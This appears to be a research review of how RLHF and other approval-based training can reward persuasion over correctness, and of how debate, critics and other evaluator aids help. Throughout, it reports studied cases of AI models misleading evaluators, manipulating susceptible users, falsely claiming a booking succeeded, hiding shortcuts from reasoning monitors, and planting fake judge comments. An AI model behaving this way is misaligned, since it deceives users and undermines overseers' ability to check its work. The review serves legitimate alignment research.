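Chandna and colleagues write that the original paper never mentions these features, which is slightly too strong. An appendix lists the reward model's inputs, and the story isn't among them. But the same list also omits the story from the inputs of the model being trained, which did receive the first part of it, so a reader could hardly have worked out what happened. The list also doesn't mention shortened stories.

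### The corrected run

Chandna and colleagues retrained the question-answering model with the general reward model, but made three changes. First, they gave both models the full story. To fit it, they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which accepts 128,000 tokens. Second, they had the question-answering model write its reasoning before its answer. Third, they gave the reward model fuller instructions on how to judge arguments.

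This time, accuracy rose along with reward. It went from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to 50%. The model also no longer favoured one letter so heavily. The training curve starts lower, at 36%, and ends at 70%. Since the questions had two options, a score far below 50% suggests that many responses contained no usable answer. Some responses early in training did run out of space before giving an answer, so part of the gain came from the model learning to finish its responses.

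In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and instructions but went back to giving the model shortened stories and the reward model none. Accuracy stayed close to chance. Since that model could also learn to finish its answers, most of the climb from about 50% to 72% probably came from having the story.

The same run weakens another of Chandna and colleagues' conclusions, that the missing information was entirely responsible for the reward hacking. They define reward hacking as accuracy falling as the reward rises. When they took the information away again, the reward rose but accuracy still did not fall, so the new model or the new instructions must have been enough to prevent the fall. They acknowledge that they didn't separate these two changes, and argue that the original result is fragile whichever one was responsible.

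Their definition is also stricter than the original claim requires. Wen and colleagues reported that people's approval rose while correctness barely changed, so the claim can hold without accuracy falling. A model whose accuracy stayed near chance could still have learned to write more persuasive arguments. Without human evaluators, the reanalysis could not determine whether this happened.

The absence of human evaluators also limits what the main corrected run can show, because a model can become more accurate and more misleading at the same time. Suppose its accuracy rises from 50% to 72% while the false positive rate rises from 45% to 70%. Out of 100 answers, evaluators would accept about 20 wrong ones instead of about 23. Users would be slightly better off, but each remaining error would be much harder to catch. Chandna and colleagues argue, plausibly, that a model has to learn to exploit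 the reward model before it can exploit people in the same way. But rising accuracy doesn't rule out that the model is exploiting the reward model, since a reward model can give high scores to both right answers and persuasive wrong ones.

The reanalysis was also limited by computing power. Each run with full stories took eight high-end processors about three days, and the new model needed some manual tuning. The jump in accuracy is too large to dismiss, but it comes from only one of the three original setups.

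### The reply

The original researchers replied in a statement that the critics printed with an earlier version of their post. They disputed that the missing information was a mistake, and wrote that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design because the experiment was a "model organism", a deliberately simplified case built to study a problem. They argued that a reward model without the article simulates people with limited time, who can't read a long article to check every answer. They added that much RL software shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to do so.

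The argument about limited time is somewhat persuasive. Raters often do judge answers without opening the source, and a reward model trained on their verdicts will learn to accept unsupported claims. The reply cites earlier debate experiments as precedent, but the judges in those experiments, who also lacked the full story, had a tool that confirmed whether a quotation was real. Some could also read opposing arguments or question the AI. The reward model had none of these aids, and it was also more restricted than the study's freelancers, who could read the story for three minutes.

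The defence of shortened inputs is weaker. A developer might shorten a few very long documents to save money, but training a model mainly on questions it can't answer would waste the remaining computing power, because the model could learn little from them except how to guess persuasively.

The two sides also disagree about what "unintended" means. The original researchers point out that they never told the model to deceive, trained it on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They regard intention as a matter of degree. The critics think the experiment belongs with those that provoke misleading behaviour on purpose, because it rewarded the model for sounding right when being right was nearly impossible.

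A commenter on the critique found the "model organism" description hard to reconcile with the paper. Wen and colleagues had contrasted their work with an earlier study that used "brittle rewards designed to be hacked", and had attributed their own effect to "standard, innocuous practices". The commenter had read the experiment that way, as had researchers who cited it in several papers. The commenter also asked an AI model, Fable 5, to search the original code. The model reported the shortened inputs and some possible errors in the reinforcement-learning algorithm, which the commenter had not verified.

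The critics have the stronger argument. Whether training by other developers would have the same result matters more than what these developers intended, and few other developers would knowingly hide the evidence from both the model and its evaluator.

### Which claims survive

The critique doesn't dispute the human evaluators' verdicts. Freelancers who had the story, and students who could run the code, accepted more wrong outputs after the models were trained than before. These verdicts show that persuasive habits learned from a poorly informed automatic evaluator can also work on better-informed people. Before the experiment, it was possible that such habits would fool only the automatic evaluator.

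The experiment does not show that standard RLHF trains models to mislead people. In the question-answering tests, the training made persuasion the easiest way to earn reward, and accuracy rose sharply when critics corrected one of the two set-ups. The other set-up has the same faults and deserves similar doubt, although the critics did not rerun it.

The length limits cast less doubt on the programming result. Most problem descriptions fit within the limit, and the critics would be somewhat surprised if the limits explained most of the effect. But the result is best read as evidence about training on a few simple tests. It supports the claim about human feedback only to the extent that human approval rewards the same things as those tests. The correlation of 0.59 between the proxy and human verdicts is reasonable support for that.

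Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They say the incentive is clear in theory and has already had this effect in products whose developers optimized for user feedback. But they argue that the experiment provides little evidence about how strong the incentive is in standard RLHF, which relies on paid annotators rather than users.

Reward hacking can also occur when the judge isn't missing any information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a weaker AI judge's approval of its mathematics answers. The judge had the whole question and solution, but the reward kept rising while the model's accuracy and the judge's reliability fell. This result doesn't show whether people would have been fooled too. To test that for RLHF, researchers would need to train a model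 and a reward model that both have the full text, then ask people to judge the wrong answers from before and after training.

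## Other evidence that training for approval separates approval from correctness

RLHF can go wrong because the reward model misjudges what people would approve of, or because people approve of wrong answers. Wen and colleagues tried to study both errors with human evaluators, but problems in their code leave much of the question unanswered. Most of the other research studies only one of the two errors, and much of it involves no human evaluators.

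### Over-optimization curves

The first careful measurements concerned errors in the reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) asked how hard a developer can optimize against a reward model before the answers get worse. Using human judges would have required a very large number of paid comparisons, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and defined its scores as the truth.

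The gold model scored pairs of answers, and its higher-scoring answer in each pair was labeled as preferred. Smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from up to 90,000 of these comparisons. The researchers then optimized a version of GPT-3 to produce answers that a proxy scored highly, and checked how the gold model scored the same answers.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt and the proxy picks its favourite, so the model itself doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model. For both, the researchers measured how far the answers had moved from the starting model's by the KL divergence, which is zero when two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they come apart. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of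 the KL divergence, these formulas fit the average gold score, R:

Best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × log d)

R is the gain over the starting model. Roughly, α measures how much optimization helps at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Researchers have to estimate both from data, and the values differ between the two methods. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning.

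Suppose that for best-of-n α is 1 and β is 0.25, and that the proxy score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d. These values are invented, but the shape is the one that Gao and colleagues found:

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 3.44 | 0.81 |
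| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at about 150 answers, and by 60,000 a third of the gain is lost. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer who saw only that score would think that every increase in n had helped. At 60,000, the chosen answers are still better than a single random one.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

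One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy model scored "A sponge" highest out of 10 answers. The top answer out of 100 was a description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The top answer out of 30,000 was about potholes, and its gold score was 0.55. The smooth curves therefore describe averages over many prompts. The gold model is also a doubtful stand-in for the truth, since it scored the pothole answer above the correct one.

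Gao and colleagues distinguish two main ways for the proxy and gold scores to separate. The simpler one is random error, where the answer with the highest proxy score is often one that the proxy happened to overrate. If the proxy's errors vary as much as the gold scores do, an answer with a proxy score two points above average typically has a gold score only one point above average. These errors make the top answer's proxy score too high, but under the usual assumptions they can't make the gold score fall.

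A fall happens only if the proxy is wrong about unusual answers in particular. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the proxy's training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues think this second kind of error causes most of the decline. Larger proxies showed less of it, and more training data also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

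Surprisingly, a stronger model didn't exploit the proxy faster. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between their proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is weak evidence about how a growing capability gap affects over-optimization, because it compares only two models. Neither could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and Gao and colleagues warn that the formulas may fail for models that can.

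### Later tests of the curves

The rise and fall also appears in direct alignment, where developers train a language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the true score as the share of comparisons that a model won, with GPT-4 as the judge. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve.

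Fresh feedback reduces over-optimization but doesn't eliminate it. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of training. In each round, they used the gold model to judge the latest answers, trained a new proxy on those judgments, and trained the language model again. The proxies became harder to exploit, especially when trained on the comparisons from all earlier rounds together. Most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimization remained after the fourth. Gao and colleagues had predicted that splitting the same training into k rounds would add β × d × log k to the gold score. Under that formula, going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two, so a slowdown is expected.

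Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far the number of comparisons limits the gain. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain can't exceed:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of the true scores and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit, so a developer with few comparisons should stop optimizing early. Collecting more comparisons raises the limit set by the data slowly. When p is 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only 37%.

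They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. The highest gold score closely followed the square root of log M, even with a third of the labels reversed at random. The exact form is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted the smallest proxy's results about equally well.

The shape of the curve depends on how the proxy is wrong. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that the rise and fall is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that, for other kinds of proxy error, their analysis also allows steady improvement, an immediate decline, or a decline followed by a recovery. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them perfectly,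 so selecting the highest-rated answer does no harm.

These experiments establish the first of the two errors well, but they all use another model as the standard. In real RLHF, human labelers take the gold model's place, and even a perfect reward model would learn their mistakes. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work.

### Do people reward agreement?

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) examined the human judgments themselves, using choices between pairs of responses in a public dataset that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. The researchers described each pair by 23 features, such as whether a response matched the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from those features. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices that weren't used to fit it. A preference model with 52 billion parameters,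 trained on the same data, was about 72% accurate, so the features captured most of what a reward model could learn from these choices. With the other features held equal, people tended to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs.

That is the kind of consistent error a reward model learns, but it is an error only if the beliefs are wrong, since someone who states a correct belief ought to get agreement. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) therefore graded the responses in three preference datasets by whether agreement was justified. Preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, the size of the difference varied between datasets, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. Preference data therefore pushes models towards flattery only in some cases, depending on the subject and on how the dataset's makers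 collected the judgments.

A small or local bias can still have large effects once training amplifies it. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when this happens. They define sycophancy as agreeing with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. They study an idealized form of RLHF that multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(s × r), where r is the answer's reward and s is the strength of optimization, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Sycophancy rises exactly when the average of exp(s × r) is higher among answers that agree with the false belief than among answers that correct it.

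Suppose the starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer earns one point more than every correcting answer. After training, the model agrees 40% of the time if s is 1 and 65% of the time if s is 2. A model that starts at 1% reaches only about 3% and 7%. A model that is already confident of the facts therefore agrees with the false belief much less often after training, even with the same biased reward.

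Average rewards can be misleading when optimization is strong. Suppose correcting answers all earn 0, while 95% of agreeing answers earn −1 and the other 5% earn 4. Correction has the higher average reward, and weak optimization makes the model slightly less sycophantic. But with s equal to 1, agreement rises from 20% to about 44%, because strong optimization heavily favors the few agreeing answers that earn 4. A developer who checked only average rewards, or only an early stage of training, would expect agreement to fall.

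Shapira and colleagues trace the reward difference to a bias in the labellers' choices. In their computational experiments, these differences were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They deliberately added a bias in some experiments, so those are better evidence that the mechanism works than that human preferences usually trigger it. Their theory also suggests a remedy, a penalty on agreement just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the starting model's level.

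### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and withdrew it within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

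A fuller account, OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, lists several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to sycophancy once they were combined. Willison (2025) highlights OpenAI's statement that it believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal.

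OpenAI's release process included a comparison in which a small number of users tried the new model. OpenAI judged the results partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback and by which of two answers users preferred, so the training and the test shared a measure. If users press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on that signal will tend to do well in a test that uses it again, and the flattery will go undetected.

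This case involves real users on a huge scale, which no laboratory study offers. It is much weaker evidence about cause, because several things changed at once and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated them. The company also didn't publish how often users approved of wrong answers, so we can't calculate a false positive rate from this case. Some users may have noticed the flattery, enjoyed it and pressed thumbs-up anyway, in which case better checking skills would not help.

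### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues had studied this kind of feedback a few months earlier in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on the approval of simulated users, played by language models, who wanted emotional support, advice or help with a booking. The models learned to win approval by manipulation and deception. For example, some booking assistants told users that a booking had succeeded when it had failed.

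In one version, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded manipulation. The models learned to recognize those users and manipulate them, while behaving properly with most of the others. Measuring approval and correctness on an average user can therefore miss the manipulation. A test with 50 randomly chosen users would have a 36% chance of including none of the susceptible 2%. Mixing in safety training, or using an AI judge to filter the training data, helped in some cases but in others led to subtler manipulation.

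The experiment isolates the cause better than the GPT-4o case does, because the researchers controlled the feedback. But they also decided how the simulated users would respond, so the experiment doesn't show how many real people would reward the same behaviour. It does show that reinforcement learning will find and exploit such users if they exist.

### Invented citations

An invented citation looks as good as a real one to an evaluator who doesn't look it up. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) tested whether training teaches models to exploit this. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and methods before querying any model, so the failed predictions are as informative as the successful ones.

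Naboulsi asked twelve versions of openly available models 900 questions on law, science and medicine. The versions ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to models at later stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure sources that a model had probably not memorized, and the rest had no correct source. An AI judge with web search checked whether the cited works existed.

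Models invented citations in 4.8% of cases before the later training stages and 56.7% after them. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the trained models but lowered it in the three original base models. The effect of asking differed by 47.8 percentage points between the two groups. Asking for a longer answer had a smaller effect, so length doesn't explain the result.

Naboulsi predicted that training would raise the rate of invented citations most where the incentive to invent them was strongest. If models invented citations simply because they couldn't recall real ones, they should instead do so about equally often for obscure and nonexistent sources. The prediction, which mattered most for the reward-hacking explanation, failed. With twelve models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three models raised that chance to 83%, but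 the result was still null, and the estimate was slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. One of the added base models also invented more citations when asked for them, unlike the first three base models.

Later training teaches models to follow instructions, which could explain much of what remains. A model told to supply references it doesn't know may make them up even if it was never rewarded for looking well sourced. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and says that settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

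The study also trained a simple statistical model to choose between answers by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the cited works existed. It preferred the trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. An evaluator who doesn't check citations could therefore reward invented ones, but no human raters took part, so the study doesn't show that people judge answers this way. The AI judge also made errors. When its web search worked badly, it tended to classify real works as invented, and only one person had checked its verdicts.

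### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

In an accident at Google, training removed evidence that evaluators could have used. Developers often read a model's written reasoning, or have another model read it, to look for cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning in one training run.

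Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a training run with a penalty on the model's reasoning. During the run, the model's use of words related to shortcuts fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The first figure alone might have looked like better behaviour. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Open discussion of shortcuts stayed about the same in a comparable run without the penalty, so the penalty probably made the model mention them less. The penalized run was small and not part of any production model.

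The 61% refers to wording, and the number of openly acknowledged shortcuts probably fell much less. If the 26% rise reflects the true number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while acknowledged ones fell only from about 89 to 80. Most of the damage to oversight therefore came from new shortcuts that the model didn't mention.

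This is a different problem from misleading a human judge. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, people examined finished answers and accepted more of the wrong ones. In Google's run, the model's reasoning revealed shortcuts less often, but the solutions may not have become more convincing, and nobody measured whether people accepted them. The figures also don't show that the model was trying to hide anything, since penalizing a kind of sentence makes it rarer with or without such an aim. In both cases, though, training on a sign of good behaviour made the sign less informative. Google gives the episode as an example of why it does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

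### When training for correctness makes checking harder

Training can make evaluators less accurate even when it doesn't reward approval. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI showed this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They trained a model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its solutions became more accurate but harder to follow. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking these solutions as checking less optimized ones.

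The likely reason is that the reward did not favour readable solutions. A model may skip steps or use a compressed style that helps it reach the answer but is hard to follow. Rewarding approval at least encourages the model to be clear, but it also encourages the model to seem clear when it is wrong.

To get the benefit without that drawback, the researchers trained three models against each other. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A "helpful" prover earned reward for correct solutions that the verifier scored highly, and a "sneaky" prover earned reward for wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In each round, the verifier learned from the sneaky prover's latest wrong solutions, and then both provers trained against the improved verifier.

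People then checked the solutions, with 45 seconds for each. As the provers trained, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately and the sneaky prover's less accurately. Both legibility to a small model and the ability to deceive it therefore carried over to people. Training the helpful prover to be clear also left it less accurate than the model trained for correctness alone.

The result for the sneaky prover agrees with Wen and colleagues' human evaluations, but here the researchers rewarded the tricks on purpose. The result for the model trained on correctness makes other experiments harder to interpret. If evaluators become less accurate after RLHF, the cause may be training for approval, but optimization of any kind might have made the outputs harder to read. Researchers need a comparison model trained on correctness to tell which. The training also relied on answer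 keys for school mathematics throughout, so the method doesn't yet help where the correct answer is unknown.

### Which evidence involves people

In this ranking, the studies that observe human judgments most directly come first:

| Evidence | Who judged the outputs | Check on the judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | People with 45 seconds per solution | Answer key |
| *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* and *From Preference Data to Personalization* | People choosing between responses | None in the first; grading of whether agreement was justified in the second |
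| OpenAI on GPT-4o | ChatGPT users | None published |
| Shapira and colleagues | Reward models learned from preferences | Prompts with known false beliefs |
| Gao and colleagues and later curves | Proxy reward models, or direct training on preferences | A stronger model |
| Williams and colleagues | Simulated users | Researchers' control of the scenarios |
| Naboulsi | A statistical model of citation features | AI judge with web search |
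| Google | Nobody judged whether the solutions were convincing | Signs of shortcuts in the solutions |

Ranking the studies by how well each isolates a cause would change the order. Gao and colleagues and Williams and colleagues would move up because they controlled the reward, and OpenAI's account would move down. The preference datasets record human choices directly, but they can't show how much training amplifies a bias because they don't include a trained model. Even in the study by Kirchner and colleagues, no model was trained on ordinary human approval.

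## How much of the gap assistance to the evaluator closes

Most evaluators in the experiments on training for approval judged outputs without help. Developers can also give evaluators assistance, such as an AI that lists possible errors or argues against the answer, so the gap between a model and its evaluator can be measured with or without assistance. Suppose a person catches 30% of a model's errors unaided and 60% with an AI critic. The unaided figure shows how much oversight depends on the critic. The assisted figure matters more for training, because the model's reward comes from the verdicts evaluators actually give. With the critic, the person approves 40% of the model's wrong outputs instead of 70%, and training will favour the mistakes that the person misses even with the critic's help.

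The difference between the unaided and assisted gaps can also grow as models improve, because people's unaided skill changes little from one model to the next, while an AI critic can be as capable as the model it criticizes. Scalable oversight researchers hope this will keep the assisted gap small even when the unaided gap is large.

### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of how much a method helps is the performance gap recovered:

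performance gap recovered = (method − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

For an assisted evaluator, "weak" is the accuracy without help, and the strong ceiling is the accuracy that ideal supervision would give. If unaided evaluators are right 60% of the time, experts 90% and assisted evaluators 75%, the assistance recovers half of the 30-point gap. The 55% and 63% from the 2022 sandwiching experiment were calculated the same way, but the measure had a different name.

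In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the measure to study whether a strong model trained on a weak supervisor's flawed labels would simply copy the mistakes. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those labels. To get the ceiling, they separately trained the larger model on correct labels.

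The larger models consistently did better than their supervisors. On language tasks, GPT-4 trained with a GPT-2-level supervisor typically recovered about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when training also encouraged confident predictions. Results were much worse for reward modelling, the part of this experiment closest to RLHF.

Nobody helped the evaluator here. The larger model had probably already learned a lot about the tasks, and flawed labels were enough to draw that knowledge out. Burns and colleagues warn that drawing out knowledge may be harder with superhuman models. Today's models were trained on many examples of people doing these tasks well, but training data may never include superhuman work. A future model may also predict human errors well enough to imitate them.

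The measure becomes unstable when weak and strong performance are close, because it divides by the difference between them. If weak performance is 70% and strong performance is 72%, one extra point of accuracy adds 50 percentage points to the gap recovered. *EnsemW2S* (2025) reports a figure above 100% for two neighbouring sizes of GPT-2, which means that the model trained on weak labels beat the one trained on correct labels.

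A modest gain can also sound large when the gap is small. In their 2026 experiment on debate training, Kenton and colleagues report that adding a critic recovered 45% of the gap. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward, so the critic recovered 2.1 of 4.7 points. If the true accuracy with the critic were one point lower, which is within the margin of error, the share would fall to about 24%.

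The share of the gap recovered also depends on the choice of floor. That calculation uses the performance of the model trained without a critic, whereas Burns and colleagues used the weak supervisor's own performance. The judge in the debate experiment could solve 66.7% of the problems. With that as the floor, training recovered 76% of the gap with the critic and 56% without it.

Calculating the measure requires a ceiling, which comes from correct labels or from experts. Neither can provide one when a model outperforms every expert on a task with no answer key.

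### Debate and consultancy

In AI debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. The method relies on lies being harder to defend than to refute. Researchers usually compare it with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer and the judge can ask it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half the time, and the judge doesn't know when.

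*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods using two-answer questions about the QuALITY stories. The AIs could read the story but the judges could not. A tool marked quotations that matched the text, so judges could at least trust that those were accurate.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 60% | 48% |
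| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Judge who can read the story | 89% or more (earlier work) | 92.5% |

For the model judges, debate closed about 63% of the gap and consultancy 13%. For people, debate closed 97% of the gap if the ceiling is 89% accuracy, but 70% if it is 100%. The true ceiling is probably between the two, because the researchers kept only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly.

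The human judges' confidence also indicated how likely they were to be right. In one version of debate, they were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Letting judges ask the debaters questions made no difference to accuracy.

More persuasive consultants made the model judges less accurate. Because a consultant defends the right answer half the time, accuracy under consultancy equals balanced accuracy. Suppose a judge accepts 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and a more persuasive consultant raises these rates to 95% and 55%. Accuracy then falls from 77.5% to 70%. A consultant who always persuaded the judge would reduce it to 50%.

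Accuracy rose instead when the debaters were more persuasive. Persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. This is encouraging, but the debaters' main advantage was having the text, and a true quotation is easy to recognize once someone has found it.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried to separate the effect of judges lacking information from the effect of their lacking skill. They used nine tasks and model judges of varying strength. On three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judges could not. On the other six, which included mathematics, logic and questions about images, judges and debaters had the same information.

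Judges did better with debate than with consultancy on every task. They also did better with debate than when they answered alone without the article, but not better than when they answered alone with it. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate had little or no advantage over answering alone. Much of the benefit in the earlier experiment may therefore have come from debaters finding evidence, which is little help to a judge who has all the evidence but can't follow the reasoning.

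The researchers call consultancy a weak comparison because an adviser who is wrong half the time is a severe handicap, so they also let the consultant choose which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use, where, as *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, one person decides whether to accept one model's answer. Judges accepted the consultant's answer equally often whether it was right or wrong, so their balanced accuracy was about 50%. In debate, they accepted the model's chosen answer somewhat less often than in consultancy when it was right, and much less often when it was wrong.

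### A score for rewarding the truth

Judge accuracy can be high even if nothing discourages a model from lying. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a judge who believes whatever the model says. This judge is usually right if the model is usually truthful, but provides no oversight.

They propose measuring how much better a model does by telling the truth. An AI argues for the right answer in one run and for the wrong answer in another. The agent score difference is:

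log p(right) − log p(wrong)

Here p(right) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after the AI has argued for it, and p(wrong) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after the AI has argued for that one. The two probabilities come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the score is 0.29. If the judge believes everything the AI argues, both are 1 and the score is 0, so the AI gains nothing by being truthful.

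A small test used 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and stronger models, some with a calculator, as the other AIs. The reported version of the score is twice the difference between the two probabilities, so it can range from −2 to 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Judge alone | 1.24 |
| One argument, no conversation | 1.23 |
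| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

The second row is a reason to read the first with caution. When the judge works alone, a model scores well by agreeing with what the judge already believes, and on these easy problems the judge was usually right. Debate only slightly improved on the judge's accuracy when working alone. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument, so being able to ask questions seems to have made this judge easier to mislead.

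The score is realistic only if the lies are. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues told ordinary models to defend wrong answers, and a model that had learned to deceive might do it better. They suggest looking at the worst cases as well as the average, since one successful lie can do serious damage.

### Debates with newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on people, with Claude Opus 4.5 as a far stronger debater than the 2024 models. Before and after reading a debate, participants chose between two claims about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft policy or mirror life. About half started with a false belief about the general topic.

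Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. Pooling several people's verdicts and giving confident ones more weight gave the best result, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy.

The gain from debate is statistically significant but easy to overrate. The debate group started well below the 50% expected from guessing, so guessing every answer would have produced more than half of the improvement. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the consultancy group had 80. With groups this small, the nine-point difference between their final scores could be due to chance.

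Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% to 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85% to 79% (which could be chance), and several others barely changed.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. A strong model solved programming problems or visual logic puzzles, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with the solution. In neither role did it have to defend an answer it would not have chosen. A weaker model with access to everything then judged whether the solution was right.

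The critic helped in three of the five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected right solutions about as often as before. The critic in these pairings was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges did much less of their own checking after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

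Training is a harder test because the models adapt to the judge. In the 2026 training experiment by Kenton and colleagues, one model learned both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the solver learned tricks such as inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge, and it eventually did this in almost every solution. With a critic, the solver did not develop these tricks and kept its peak accuracy, and the judge stayed reliable for much longer. This stability may matter more than the two extra points of accuracy, since a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

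The critic also had to be constrained. In early runs without a word limit, it won almost every time by writing long critiques that impressed the judge. With a weakened judge, it made up quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem. Adding a round in which the solver could reply partly compensated for the judge's weakness. Telling the critic to confirm correct solutions made no difference, because it was rewarded only for convincing the judge that solutions were wrong.

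### Written critiques of code

A simpler form of assistance is a list of possible errors. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) used RLHF to train a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, on contractors' ratings of code critiques. Because contractors might prefer an impressive critique to an accurate one, the researchers first paid them to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The same contractors then rated critiques of the altered programs, knowing which bug each critique should mention.

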